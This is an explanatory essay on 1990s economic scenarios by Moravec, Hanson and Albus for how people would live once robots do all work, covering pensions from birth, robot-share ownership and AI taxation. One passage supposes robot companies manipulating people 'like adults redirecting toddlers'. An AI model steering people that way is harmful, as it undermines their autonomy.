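# 1990s economic scenarios of humans living on after robots outcompete human labor

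## What did 1990s writers expect machines to do to human work?

In the 1990s a handful of writers tried to describe an economy in which machines do every job better or more cheaply than people, who still need something to live on. The most detailed accounts came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who became an economist. Moravec expected robots to take over all essential work by about the middle of the twenty-first century, and proposed taxing fully automated companies to pay everyone a pension from birth. Hanson instead considered computer copies of particular human brains. He argued that because such copies can be made quickly and cheaply, wages would fall a long way even while total wealth grew.

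### The authors and their readers

Moravec came to the subject by trying to make a robot cross a room. He spent most of the 1970s on the problem, he recalls in *Superhumanism*, Platt's interview with him for Wired magazine (October 1995). By 1979 the robot reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), which he posted online, adds that he disagreed at the time with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, who held that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec had seen how hard it was for a computer to process a million-point image and thought the computers were far too weak, a view that underlies nearly all his later forecasts.

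Hanson took an odder route. The moderator of one of his later talks introduced him as an economics professor at George Mason University who had spent nine years working on AI, statistics and hypertext at Lockheed and NASA. He published his scenario, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), in Extropy, a small magazine for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human lifespan and intelligence. Its readers also argued on the Extropians mailing list. When a subscriber could not see why uploaded people would multiply faster than "meat" ones, Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Poor Masses*, answered that they are easily copied because they are digital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, used the same list to advertise a new paper by Moravec. So Hanson and Moravec were writing mostly for enthusiasts, and reached a larger public through Wired.

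### A bakery, and a copied baker

The scenarios use a few terms from economics, most of which can be illustrated with a bakery. Suppose the owner buys a kneading machine. The machine is a *substitute* for the worker who kneaded by hand, because it takes over the job. It is a *complement* to the baker who invents the recipes, because each recipe now goes into three hundred loaves a day instead of a hundred, which makes her work more valuable.

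*Marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of labor. If hiring another baker would raise a shop's daily takings by $120 after paying for flour, that baker's marginal product is $120 a day. In a competitive market, pay settles close to marginal product, because rivals would hire away a baker who was paid much less, and the owner would lose money by paying more. If the bakery has $1,000 a day left after ingredients and pays $600 of it in wages, its *labor share* is 60 percent. The other 40 percent, the *capital share*, goes to owners as profit, rent and interest.

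A *subsistence wage* is pay that just covers the cost of sustaining a worker. For a human baker, that might be $40 a day for food and a room. For a machine that bakes as well as she does, it covers power, repairs and wear on the hardware. If those come to $5 a day, no bakery will pay a human much more than $5 for the same work, which is far less than the $40 she needs to live.

In Hanson's essay, technicians create an *upload* by taking a person's brain apart, recording the state and connections of each small unit, such as a synapse or cell, and running a model of the whole brain on a computer. He compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. An upload of a baker would have her knowledge, so a second copy would need no apprenticeship.

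Hanson argued that human work would stop mattering once machines became substitutes for human workers rather than complements to them. As long as nobody can build human-level AI, he reasoned, better computers add to what a human brain can do, and most people keep spending much of their time at work, however rich they get. Having loyal human-level AI would be more like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and there would be hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. Uploads mattered to him because they would compete with human workers even if AI proved too hard to build.

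### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec expected AI to come through robots. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, explained the stages using a robot that makes beef Stroganoff in a home kitchen. The first generation follows a fixed program, so if it hits its elbow on a cabinet while chopping, its owner has to move it or ask the software maker for a fix. The second generation has several ways to do each step, each with a score. A collision lowers the score of whatever the robot just did and a success raises it, so after enough collisions the robot switches to chopping with its other hand. The third generation practices in a simulation of the kitchen, where it hits its elbow many times before cooking the real dish correctly. The fourth adds a reasoning program to the simulator. According to Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, its owner could give it an order as general as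 "earn a living".

The dates below are from the 1993 essay. The figures in the last column are from Moravec's 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Finds its way about, locates and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learns from its own successes and failures |
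| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Models the world and rehearses tasks |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Reasons |

The figure of 3,000,000 is probably a mistake. Each earlier step multiplies the computing power by about thirty, but this one only triples it. The result is also below the ten million MIPS that Moravec gives for a whole brain in the same essay. His talk the next year, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), gives 30,000,000.

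Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the size of the brain relative to the retina, and reached 100 million MIPS. Five years earlier he had multiplied by 10,000. His predicted dates hardly changed, because he believed that computing power was by then doubling every year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take only a little over three years. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that ability follows computing power.

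Moravec told Platt that around 2040 "there will be no job that people can do better than robots." Platt described how a company would automate from the bottom up, starting with assembly lines, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management. In the 1993 essay, Moravec also considered the usual hopes that shorter hours or service jobs would keep people employed. Shorter hours had spread the work around after the industrial revolution, he argued, but this time the average working day would have to shrink to practically zero to keep everyone usefully employed. Services would absorb people for a while, until almost everyone worked to amuse other people while robots grew the food and ran the factories.

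### Ricardo, Leontief and Nilsson

The worry that machines would harm workers was already old in the 1990s. The English economist David Ricardo had thought that machines, after some disruption, benefit every class. He retracted that opinion in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition (1821) of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he used a numerical example to argue that machines could injure workers.

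A capitalist who farms and makes necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 that he spends each year on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 profit. One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, £5,500 remains for wages. He still has £20,000 (£7,000 + £7,500 + £5,500) and his profit has not changed, but the fund that employs people has fallen by more than half. Economists have kept returning to this example, and Freni and Salvadori (2019), in *Ricardo on machinery*, count Wicksell, Hayek, Hicks and Samuelson among them.

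Ricardo did not think the damage had to last, because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and use the savings to hire people again. He also noted that he had imagined a sudden invention, whereas real ones arrive gradually, and he warned that a country which discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad. He assumed throughout that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", nor made without their labor. Moravec's fourth generation of robots would break that assumption, since he expected it to carry out orders such as "Make more robots".

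In Ricardo's second example, a farmer with a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would bring a better return if he fed it to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, instead compared workers to the horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983), he predicted that the human role in production would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming shrank until tractors had replaced them altogether. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, had already used horses to criticize the usual measure of labor productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers. If a farm gradually replaces its horses with tractors while its harvest stays constant, output per horse rises every year and is highest when only one horse is left. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't show that the workers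 are still needed.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who co-wrote STRIPS, the reasoning program of the early mobile robot Shakey, was more optimistic in "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income", a 1984 article for AI Magazine. He agreed that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, but pointed out that most people would rather be doing something other than their present jobs, so they ought to welcome the change. He thought they feared it because most people depend on jobs for their income and look to them for a sense of being useful. To address the economic problem, he proposed separating income from employment. A society whose machines do the work can still distribute what they produce if people can receive income other than wages. Moravec's pension from birth is one way to provide it.

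### The timetable in late 2026

Moravec predicted hardware progress well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and graphics processors sold for home computers now perform about a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is the same number if each operation counts as an instruction. Robots progressed more slowly than chips. By 2008, when Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* carried an updated text of his article, a few high-end desktop computers had reached 50,000 MIPS, ten times what he had assigned to the first generation of robots, but no first-generation robot existed. He was right about one product, a vacuum cleaner that fits under furniture and returns to a dock to recharge and empty itself. But the human-sized machine he expected by 2010, which would cook, weed, clean bathrooms and tune cars, is still not an ordinary purchase in December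 2026, some sixteen years later.

Moravec expected reasoning to come last, but it came early. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and have settled famous open problems in mathematics. Moravec had assumed that reasoning programs would get their common sense from the simulators that third-generation robots would need, but language models got much of it from text, without needing a body.

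Moravec gave two conflicting pictures of who would lose work first. The mathematician James Case (2000), reviewing Moravec's 1999 book in *Progress in Robotics*, reports that it likens the world's workforce to a triangle. Robots enter at the broad base of low-skill jobs and push people up, and finally out through the top. Case objected that computers were taking the middle, the work of managers and skilled production workers, and leaving jobs at the bottom that were not worth building a machine for. Moravec's own 1998 paper compares the advance of machines to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and the last peaks above water are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. This suggests that low-skill physical jobs such as hotel cleaning, which robots take first in the triangle, would be among the last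 to go.

So far the flood metaphor has been the better guide. Hanson's guess about uploads also holds up. He expected them to start in trades where clumsy hands and eyes are good enough, such as writing novels and doing mathematics. Most working-age adults in rich countries still have paid jobs, and 2040 is fourteen years off. But if machines keep taking over work in the present order, programmers and mathematicians will be among the first to need something like Moravec's pension, and cleaners among the last.

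## How would people be paid once robots did all the work?

In his 1993 essay, Moravec arrived at the pension from birth after ruling out easier answers, starting with shorter hours. Around 1993, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked him why labor-saving machines never seem to bring the better life they promise. Moravec answered that they did after unions spread the work around, but that this solution "has run out of steam". Unions have no work to spread if robots can do every job.

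Moravec thought people would run out of money if they instead lived by serving one another while robots ran the farms and factories. A hairdresser can buy bread today because some of her customers work in farming and manufacturing and spend part of their wages on haircuts. She returns the money to the food industry when she shops. Robots don't buy haircuts, so as they replace these workers, less and less money comes back to her, until in "the ridiculous extreme" the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

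### A village of a hundred people

For example, in a hypothetical village of 100 people, each person needs one basket of food and household goods a day, which costs $10. Forty of them work in the farms and factories, which take in $1,000 a day and, for simplicity, pay it all out in wages of $25 per worker. After buying a basket, each worker has $15 left to spend on services. The other 60 villagers provide those services and together earn $600, enough for their 60 baskets. All $1,000 therefore returns to the farms and factories, which pay it out again the next day.

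Robots now replace 30 of the 40 workers, and those 30 start selling services too. The industry pays only $250 in wages. Its ten remaining workers spend $100 of that on baskets and $150 on services. The 90 service sellers therefore earn $1.67 each and can afford 15 baskets between them. The robots could still fill 100 baskets a day, but the villagers buy only 25.

Moravec adds that prices would fall, which helps more than his account suggests. If a basket costs $2.50, the ten workers spend $25 on baskets and have $225 left for services. Each of the 90 sellers then earns $2.50 and can buy a basket, so everybody eats. The ten who kept their jobs are now rich enough to each hire nine other people full-time. But once these ten lose their jobs as well, nobody has any income, so nobody can buy a basket at any price.

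Moravec knew that he had left out the shareholders. Workers can lose their jobs to something more efficient, but shareholders collect dividends for as long as they hold their shares. Suppose five villagers own the fully automated industry, and a basket costs $10 again. If the industry sells 100 baskets, the owners share a profit of $1,000. They buy five baskets and spend the remaining $950 on services from their 95 neighbors, who earn $10 each and buy the other 95 baskets, so the money circulates as well as it did before the robots came.

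| Situation | Industry pays out per day | Price of a basket | Baskets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 workers | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| 10 workers | $250 | $10 | 25 |
| 10 workers, lower price | $250 | $2.50 | 100 |
| No workers and no owners | $0 | Any | 0 |
| 5 owners, who spend all their profit | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| 5 owners, who put half into new robots | $1,000 | $10 | 50 |

The last row deals with owners who would rather invest than spend. If they order $500 worth of new robots a day, the existing robots build those and fill only 50 baskets. The owners take five, and the other 95 villagers, who now earn $4.74 each, share the remaining 45. There are still no unsold baskets. The robots fill fewer because the other villagers can't afford more and the owners buy robots instead.

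Goods would go unsold only if the owners kept their profits as cash. That happens in slumps, and a government or central bank can respond by putting more money into circulation, so Moravec's full warehouses are a temporary problem at most. The lasting problem is that the other 95 people can get what the robots make only by selling the five owners whatever services they care to buy. The 95 could go back to growing food for one another if they had land, but the owners may hold that too.

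### Lords, commoners and voters

Moravec compared this society to feudalism, with robots as the serfs and capital in place of land. Under feudalism, a class of commoners between the serfs and the lords sold goods and services. The most prosperous sold directly to the gentry, while a larger number lived less well by trading with other townspeople.

He did not expect such a society to last. He thought a majority of commoners, with more free time and better communications than people had in 1993, would not put up with rule by "non-working hereditary capitalists" and would vote to change the system. This assumes that votes would still count when nobody needed the voters' work. He wrote that social democracies already tended to raise the lowest incomes as high as the economy could support, and that with robots this minimum would be very high.

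The tax rate needed to fund the pension is the pension times the number of people, divided by total profits. In the village, a pension of $10 a day for everyone costs $1,000, which is the industry's entire profit. If output doubles, a tax of 50 percent pays for it, and if output grows tenfold, 10 percent is enough. A society that introduces the pension too early, while the robots still produce little, has to set a very high rate.

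Moravec told Blair that redistribution was the only answer "despite my free-market reflexes", because there is no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when even at their best they are no match for the machines. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make a similar point in *Public finance in the age of AI*. The main drawback of redistribution today is that taxes on earnings discourage work. Once human work adds little to output, that matters much less, and a government can focus on the other side effects of its taxes.

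### Albus and his robot shares

Moravec credited one remedy to James Albus, who ran the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory. In Moravec's summary, Albus wanted to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries, which would make everyone a capitalist. Albus had already addressed the question in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (Albus, 1975), an essay in the science fiction magazine Analog.

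*Industrial Robot Technology and Productivity Improvement* (Albus, 1982), written for a congressional workshop on robots, is more cautious than Moravec's summary suggests. The United States then had only about 3,000 industrial robots, and Albus denied that they would cause mass unemployment. An installed robot cost $30,000 to $80,000, which he estimated paid for two to four years of one person's work. As long as the number of robots sold kept doubling about every three years, building them would create jobs about as fast as using them destroyed jobs. This reasoning fails once robots build the robots, but Albus thought that was many years away, perhaps decades.

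For the longer run, Albus suggested cutting the working week to 30, then 20, then 10 hours, until all work was voluntary. People would need another income, so he proposed that they own the machines, whether through employee stock plans, by buying a robot and hiring it out, or through "semi-public" mutual funds. If everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, he wrote, everyone would be financially independent, with or without a job, in what he called an "everypersons' aristocracy".

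Most people can't afford a robot, so Albus (2011), in *Path to a Better World*, proposed a plan he called Peoples' Capitalism. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would issue credit to local banks, which would lend it to ordinary citizens to invest in approved funds. Profits would repay the loans, and citizens would receive the rest as dividends. Suppose a woman borrows $10,000 at 3 percent interest and her fund earns 8 percent. If the whole $800 a year goes to the bank, she pays off the loan in about sixteen years and then keeps the $800 a year, without having had to save any money to invest. If the fund earns only 2 percent, the $200 doesn't cover the $300 in interest, and either she or the bank takes a loss.

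So much new credit could also push up prices. Albus proposed to prevent this with compulsory saving. Employers would withhold part of people's pay, more from high earners than from low earners, and convert it into five-year savings bonds. The government would adjust the amount every month based on the latest signs of inflation. This only works while people have pay to withhold, so it would have to be used mostly before robots took over the work. Albus expected the whole transition to take three or four decades from 2011, or until the 2040s, by which time robots would have taken the last jobs in Moravec's scenario.

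The idea still has supporters, including the Global Justice Movement (2025), which is campaigning for an Economic Democracy Act. Under the act, local banks, refinanced by the Federal Reserve, would fund an ownership account for every citizen. The group argues that the public should be able to buy companies on credit and repay the loans from the companies' future earnings, as private equity firms already do. One objection is that lenders to private equity choose their borrowers and charge for the risk, while a program for everyone would leave much of that risk with the central bank.

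### Lowering the retirement age to zero

Moravec noted that the public already owned much of the country's capital through private pension funds. But these funds mostly pay people in proportion to their past earnings, so they do little for someone who never had a job. He therefore turned to Social Security, the US public pension.

Social Security moves money from present workers to present retirees, Moravec pointed out, although Americans had originally thought of it as a fund in which workers saved for their own old age. He expected it to run short when the baby boomers retired, so the government would have to top it up from general taxes. He told Blair that this was "a glorious opportunity". Once general taxes support pensions, taxes on companies can support them too, and the number of people working no longer matters. The government could then start to retire people who had lost their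 jobs to automation, oldest first, and gradually lower the age limit until everyone qualified from birth. Moravec told Platt that "We'll levy a tax on corporations" and that everyone would receive lifetime social security payments.

Moravec's essay sets no schedule for lowering the retirement age, but his forecasts imply one. If the age had fallen steadily from 65 in 2000 to zero in 2040, it would have dropped by more than a year and a half every year. Someone who was 25 in 2000 would have retired in 2015, at 40, and a child born in 2000 would have retired at about 25. The actual retirement age has gone up. Congress had already decided in 1983 to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, in stages, because there would be too few workers for the number of retirees. Moravec gave the same reason for expecting a subsidy.

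Using an existing system has advantages, because most voters already accept that retired people may live without working, and the government already knows how to send them money. Moravec admitted that other names would do, but liked "pension" because he was describing the long retirement of the whole human race. The weakness is that the oldest people would qualify first, while automation doesn't remove jobs by age. If programmers lose their work before cleaners do, a pension that starts with the oldest wouldn't help a redundant programmer of 28, and it might tempt a cleaner of 60 to stop doing work that no machine can yet do.

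Paying everyone at once avoids this but is expensive if it starts early. Marshall Brain, who wrote about robots and jobs a decade after Moravec, proposed $25,000 a year for every American. For nearly 300 million citizens, that comes to about $7.5 trillion a year, roughly two thirds of US output in 2003. *Robotic Freedom* (Brain 2003) lists sixteen sources of money, from oil revenues to advertisements on the backs of banknotes. Brain thought the advertisements would bring in $25 per person. The list also includes a national mutual fund that would automatically receive a share, perhaps 20 percent, of every US corporation. Brain says several people had proposed such a fund but doesn't name them.

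### When the company moves next door

Each villager receives the same amount whether a fund holds half of the village's industry for everyone or the village taxes half of the profits. But ownership and taxation require different things of the state, and they have different consequences if the company leaves.

Suppose the village's industry earns $2,000 a day and pays half in tax, which covers $10 a day for each of the 100 villagers. A neighboring village then offers a tax rate of 10 percent. The industry would keep $1,800 a day there instead of $1,000, so it would move unless moving cost it more than $800 a day. The first village would then collect no tax, and the second would collect $200 a day. If the first village cut its own rate to 5 percent to win the industry back, neither village could afford much of a pension.

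Moravec expected large countries to lose importance and people to live in smaller communities, which he called tribes, each taxing the robot companies in its territory. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose its revenue, like earlier tribes that exhausted the land they lived on. It would learn "modesty of expectation". He also thought poorer countries might catch up by offering companies a site and raw materials at a lower tax, since companies would no longer need a trained workforce.

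That last remark implies a worse problem than he admitted. Skilled workers are one of the main reasons companies put up with high taxes in rich countries. When robots replace those workers, people need the tax revenue more and companies have less reason to stay and pay it. In the interview with Blair, Moravec suggested a partial solution. International rules, perhaps under something like the United Nations or the World Bank, could require a robot company to pay taxes to the people of whatever country it settled in. Such rules would stop the poorest countries from getting nothing, but unless they also set a minimum rate, companies could still push countries to compete by lowering their taxes.

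Ownership protects the villagers' income better if the company moves. If they own the whole company and it moves next door, they receive $1,800 a day after the neighbor's tax. A fund can also hold shares in many countries, much as Hanson advised individuals to spread their assets. Shareholders have a say in how a company behaves, too. For this reason, David Shapiro, in *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, wants households to hold voting shares in robot makers, data centers and the power grid. He suggests national and state wealth funds as one way to spread ownership.

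The difficulty is getting the shares. If the state buys them, it needs money, and the price will already reflect what investors expect robots to earn. If citizens buy them on credit, as Albus proposed, they or their lenders bear the risk that the price falls. If the state takes 20 percent of each company, as Brain suggested, this affects the other shareholders much like a 20 percent tax on dividends, and the founders of the next company may register it abroad. A fund therefore avoids tax competition only for companies whose shares it already holds.

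People can also lose what they own. Moravec accepted that some citizens would squander their shares and have to work for others, though it is unclear what work they would find. A monthly pension is harder to squander because people receive another payment each month. A common fund whose shares nobody can sell has the same advantage, and people still own it. Alaska has run such a fund for decades. Its Permanent Fund, built from oil revenues, paid about $1,500 to every resident in 2002, according to Brain.

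### What economists propose now

Korinek and Lockwood combine both remedies in a single model. The government can tax wages, consumption, capital income and people's initial wealth, and it can own capital itself. It pays all the proceeds to the population in equal amounts, which is very close to Moravec's pension. Their conclusions about which tax to use differ from his, at least for the period in which people still own the machines and do most of the consuming.

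Taxes on wages would fail first, because they raise less as workers' share of output falls. If workers receive 60 percent of output and pay 40 percent of that in tax, the government gets 24 percent of output. If their share falls to 5 percent, the same rate raises 2 percent. Moravec would then tax companies, but a tax on ordinary profits discourages investment. Suppose investors will pay for a robot only if it returns at least 5 percent a year, and a new model returns 6 percent. A 50 percent tax on that return would leave them 3 percent, so nobody would build the robot and it couldn't help fund the pension. Korinek and Lockwood would tax heavily only *rents*, meaning returns above the level needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as income from unimproved land or a unique set of data.

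Most of the revenue would come from a tax on consumption. An owner who postpones spending also postpones the tax, and her reward for waiting stays the same. With a tax of 25 percent on top of the price, $125 buys goods worth $100 today. If she invests the $125 at 10 percent for a year, she has $137.50, which buys goods worth $110, still 10 percent more. A consumption tax also suits Moravec's tribes, because a government can collect it where the customer lives. A robot company can move its factory to a low-tax country, but its customers still pay the tax when they buy the goods at home.

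This distinction also helps in judging recent proposals to tax AI. A *token tax* would charge for the small chunks of text a language model reads and writes, and a *compute tax* would charge for computing power. Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes in this first stage, provided only final customers pay. A family that asks a model for a recipe would pay the tax, but a bakery that uses the same model for its accounts would not, since its customers already pay tax on the bread. Taxes on computing power or robots fall on the tools of production and would discourage people from building them. An ordinary sales tax also avoids an objection that Brain raised against robot taxes. He noted that a burglar alarm replaces a security guard, so the government would have to decide whether it counts as a robot.

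In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. In the village, the robots would control the industry and put the entire $1,000 a day into more robots. A consumption tax would then raise nothing, because nobody would buy a basket. Money would stop flowing back to people, as Moravec worried, but the warehouses would not be full, because the robots would have no reason to fill baskets.

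At that point Korinek and Lockwood do recommend taxing the machines' capital directly. They treat it as a harvesting problem, like fishing from a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent. If the machines own $100 trillion and their capital grows by 10 percent a year, a 4 percent tax yields about $4 trillion in the first year and still lets the capital grow by about 6 percent, so the yield doubles roughly every twelve years. Moravec's tax on fully automated companies fits this second stage much better than the decades before it.

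Other economists are more worried about inequality among the owners. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, when more tools made each worker more valuable and so raised wages. This no longer holds if machines also replace the workers. If one family has $100,000 that grows by 2 percent a year after spending, and another has $10 million that grows by 6.3 percent, the second family goes from 100 times as rich as the first to almost 800 times as rich in fifty years.

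If a plan handed out shares once and then left people alone, differences in saving and investment would soon make them unequal, even if everyone began with the same two robots. A common fund does better because everyone in it earns the same return, but it has to be able to buy the best investments. A fund that buys only listed shares misses whatever a company gains before it goes public. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell argues that the privatization of returns is already concentrating wealth.

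Trammell and Patel propose a progressive, global tax on capital, which they call "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme" (quoted in Albrecht's 2026 reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). The tax has to be global because, as Moravec pointed out, capital leaves places that tax it heavily. In a note on the essay, Patel is gloomier and says that they see no obvious solution.

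Albrecht complains that the debate conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. These questions also affect the pension. If robots worth $1,000 earn $400 a year but last only four years, replacing them costs $250 a year, which leaves $150 for owners and pensioners together. In *Dos Capital*, another reply, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated.

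Korinek and Lockwood describe the problem and list the proposals without mentioning Moravec, Hanson or Albus. They take their idea of transformative AI from writings from 2018 and later, and much of their tax theory from a 1976 theorem. Trammell and Patel begin with Piketty. Patel finds it "weird how little thought has gone into what to do about it", although Albus and Moravec had worked on much the same question decades earlier. The newer work adds things the older proposals lacked, most importantly an explanation of which taxes discourage investment.

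Korinek and Lockwood place public wealth funds and broad share ownership before the first stage, together with *windfall clauses*, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. These measures work like insurance because a fund that buys early gains a great deal if AI takes over most work, and if it doesn't, people still have their wages. The economist Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change in taxation to the creation of the welfare state and the introduction of the income tax, and notes that governments sometimes made such changes late. A late tax can still raise money, but a fund that waits until everyone expects robots to take over has to pay full price for its shares.

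Early buying is hardest for countries with little money to invest. Poor countries have often grown by using cheap labor to attract companies, and Trammell argues in the Forethought interview that this catch-up growth could end. Moravec's alternative, lower taxes, would attract the robots but raise little revenue. A global tax would solve the revenue problem, but governments would still have to agree on how to divide the proceeds, and Moravec expected each tribe to share out only the taxes it collected.

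## Would people live well on money they had not earned?

Moravec expected people to adapt easily to receiving a pension from birth, because he thought their ancestors had lived much the same way. In his 1993 essay, he looked to hunter-gatherers, the citizens of rich oil states, the Swiss, and the heirs of wealthy families as examples. He considered retirement communities too sleepy to be a guide, since most residents had finished their life's work and were losing their health.

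He wrote that in a good climate, an afternoon of picking berries or catching fish feeds a hunter-gatherer for several days, leaving time for children, friends and rest. Evolution also gave people a capacity for hard work, but only for bad years, and civilization made such work routine. According to Case, Moravec's 1999 book puts the working day of Stone Age villagers at two to four hours.

Moravec compared the robots to the foreign workers that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hired with oil money. Citizens of these countries had free health care and schooling, and either undemanding government jobs or welfare. Most seemed to him "happy to simply live their lives". Most Swiss people worked, but welfare and Italian immigrants spared them the unpleasant jobs that people elsewhere took out of desperation. He added that wealthy families often produce generations of contented,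 even smug, heirs.

### Tribes without cities

Moravec thought Western democracies might become "lazier Switzerlands". Big cities would lose their economic advantages, and people with personal robots and good communications would scatter to places with more room. They would own less, because a robot could make a chair when someone needed it and turn it back into raw material afterwards. Their social life would move into "tribes of common interest", whose members might live anywhere and meet in virtual worlds. His model was Usenet, a network of discussion groups that had about ten million subscribers in 1993. Some tribes would imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do, and others would adopt customs more bizarre than any he knew.

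He also expected the tribes to be peaceful. He argued that crowding and stress set off reflexes that evolved for times when a group had outgrown its food supply, and that ethnic hatred is one result. Usenet is an awkward model for peaceful tribes because, as Moravec himself noted, its regular contributors formed factions that condemned and ostracized people, though probably few of them were short of food.

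The tribes would also not be entirely in control of their own lives. Robot companies competing for customers would study human psychology until they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". *Robots* (1999), a notice of his book in The Futurist, mentions his idea that people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. Some people would not mind this, but it differs from the life of a hunter-gatherer, who has to know a great deal to get food.

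### How long do hunter-gatherers work?

The idea that Stone Age people had short workdays comes mostly from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins. In *The Original Affluent Society*, he argued that people can satisfy their wants either by producing much or by desiring little, and that hunter-gatherers were affluent because they desired little. Even if he was right, this gives Moravec's argument little support, because robots would increase production without reducing what people want.

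In *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”*, Kaplan examined the two surveys on which Sahlins mainly relied. In one, in northern Australia in 1948, researchers persuaded nine adults at a mission station to live on wild food for eleven days. They had no children to feed, and on the fifth day several of the men walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice. In the other, the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks in 1964 recording who left a camp of !Kung people in the Kalahari Desert to look for food. The adults spent about 20 hours a week looking for food. Lee's estimate more than doubled when he later added the time they spent making tools, cooking, and fetching water and firewood.

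Later researchers used better methods. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) combined 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small societies. Most of these societies farmed or herded as well as foraging. An anthropologist had visited people at random times and written down what they were doing. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues) used similar checks, made four times a day in ten camps of the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. The Agta figures below assume twelve hours of daylight.

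| People | What counts as work | Men, hours a week | Women, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung | Getting food | About 20 | About 20 |
| !Kung | Getting food, tools and housework | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Eight small societies, people who do no work for the market | All work, including childcare | 45–47 | 53 |
| Agta | Work outside the camp | 35 | 15 |
| Agta | All work, including childcare | 56 | 54 |

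So Moravec's figure is about right for getting food and far too low for work as a whole. But a comparison with modern life should count chores on both sides, and hunter-gatherers then still work somewhat less. Bhui and colleagues estimate that men who work only for the market work at least ten hours a week more than men who don't work for it at all. They found no clear difference among women. The Efe of central Africa, who came closest to living entirely by foraging, worked the second least of all the groups compared, including 14 industrialized countries. Evidence from the Agta also supports Moravec. In camps that did more farm labor and other non-foraging work, people had less leisure, and the loss fell mostly on women.

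But free time did not make these societies affluent in other ways. Kaplan cites reports that the !Kung were thin and often complained of hunger, that about half of their children died, and that life expectancy at birth was around thirty. Some of the leisure was forced on people. The G/wi, also of the Kalahari, rested in the shade from about ten until four because the heat made it dangerous to go out. Modern hunter-gatherers who can get rifles, cars and televisions seem to want them as much as anyone.

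The Agta, who are hunter-gatherers, spent about a third of daylight at leisure, and another adult was close by for 72 percent of that time. This is encouraging for people with a robot pension, provided they live near one another, which Moravec's scattered tribes often wouldn't. The larger difficulty with the comparison is that hunter-gatherers also work, and their families depend on what they bring home. A good hunter is therefore useful in a way that people supported by robots would not be.

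### Citizens and guest workers in the Gulf

Moravec's description of the oil states covers only citizens. In *GCC*, the research program GLMM puts citizens at 32 percent of Kuwait's 4.9 million residents at the end of 2024 and 56 percent of Saudi Arabia's. The United Arab Emirates doesn't publish a figure. People mostly inherit citizenship. According to Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot*, governments had to decide who was entitled to a share of the oil money, then restricted citizenship to protect its value.

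Kuwait has recently been revoking people's citizenship. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) gives a total of more than 50,000 people since September 2024, about 3 percent of the citizens in GLMM's count. An earlier tally of 37,000, in The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*, includes at least 26,000 women. The government had revoked the citizenship of foreign women who gained it by marrying Kuwaitis, going back to 1987. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that another 415 people, including a billionaire, lost theirs in October 2026. Moravec's tribes would also have to decide who belonged. Someone who lost a robot pension this way would be worse off than a former Kuwaiti, who can still look for a job.

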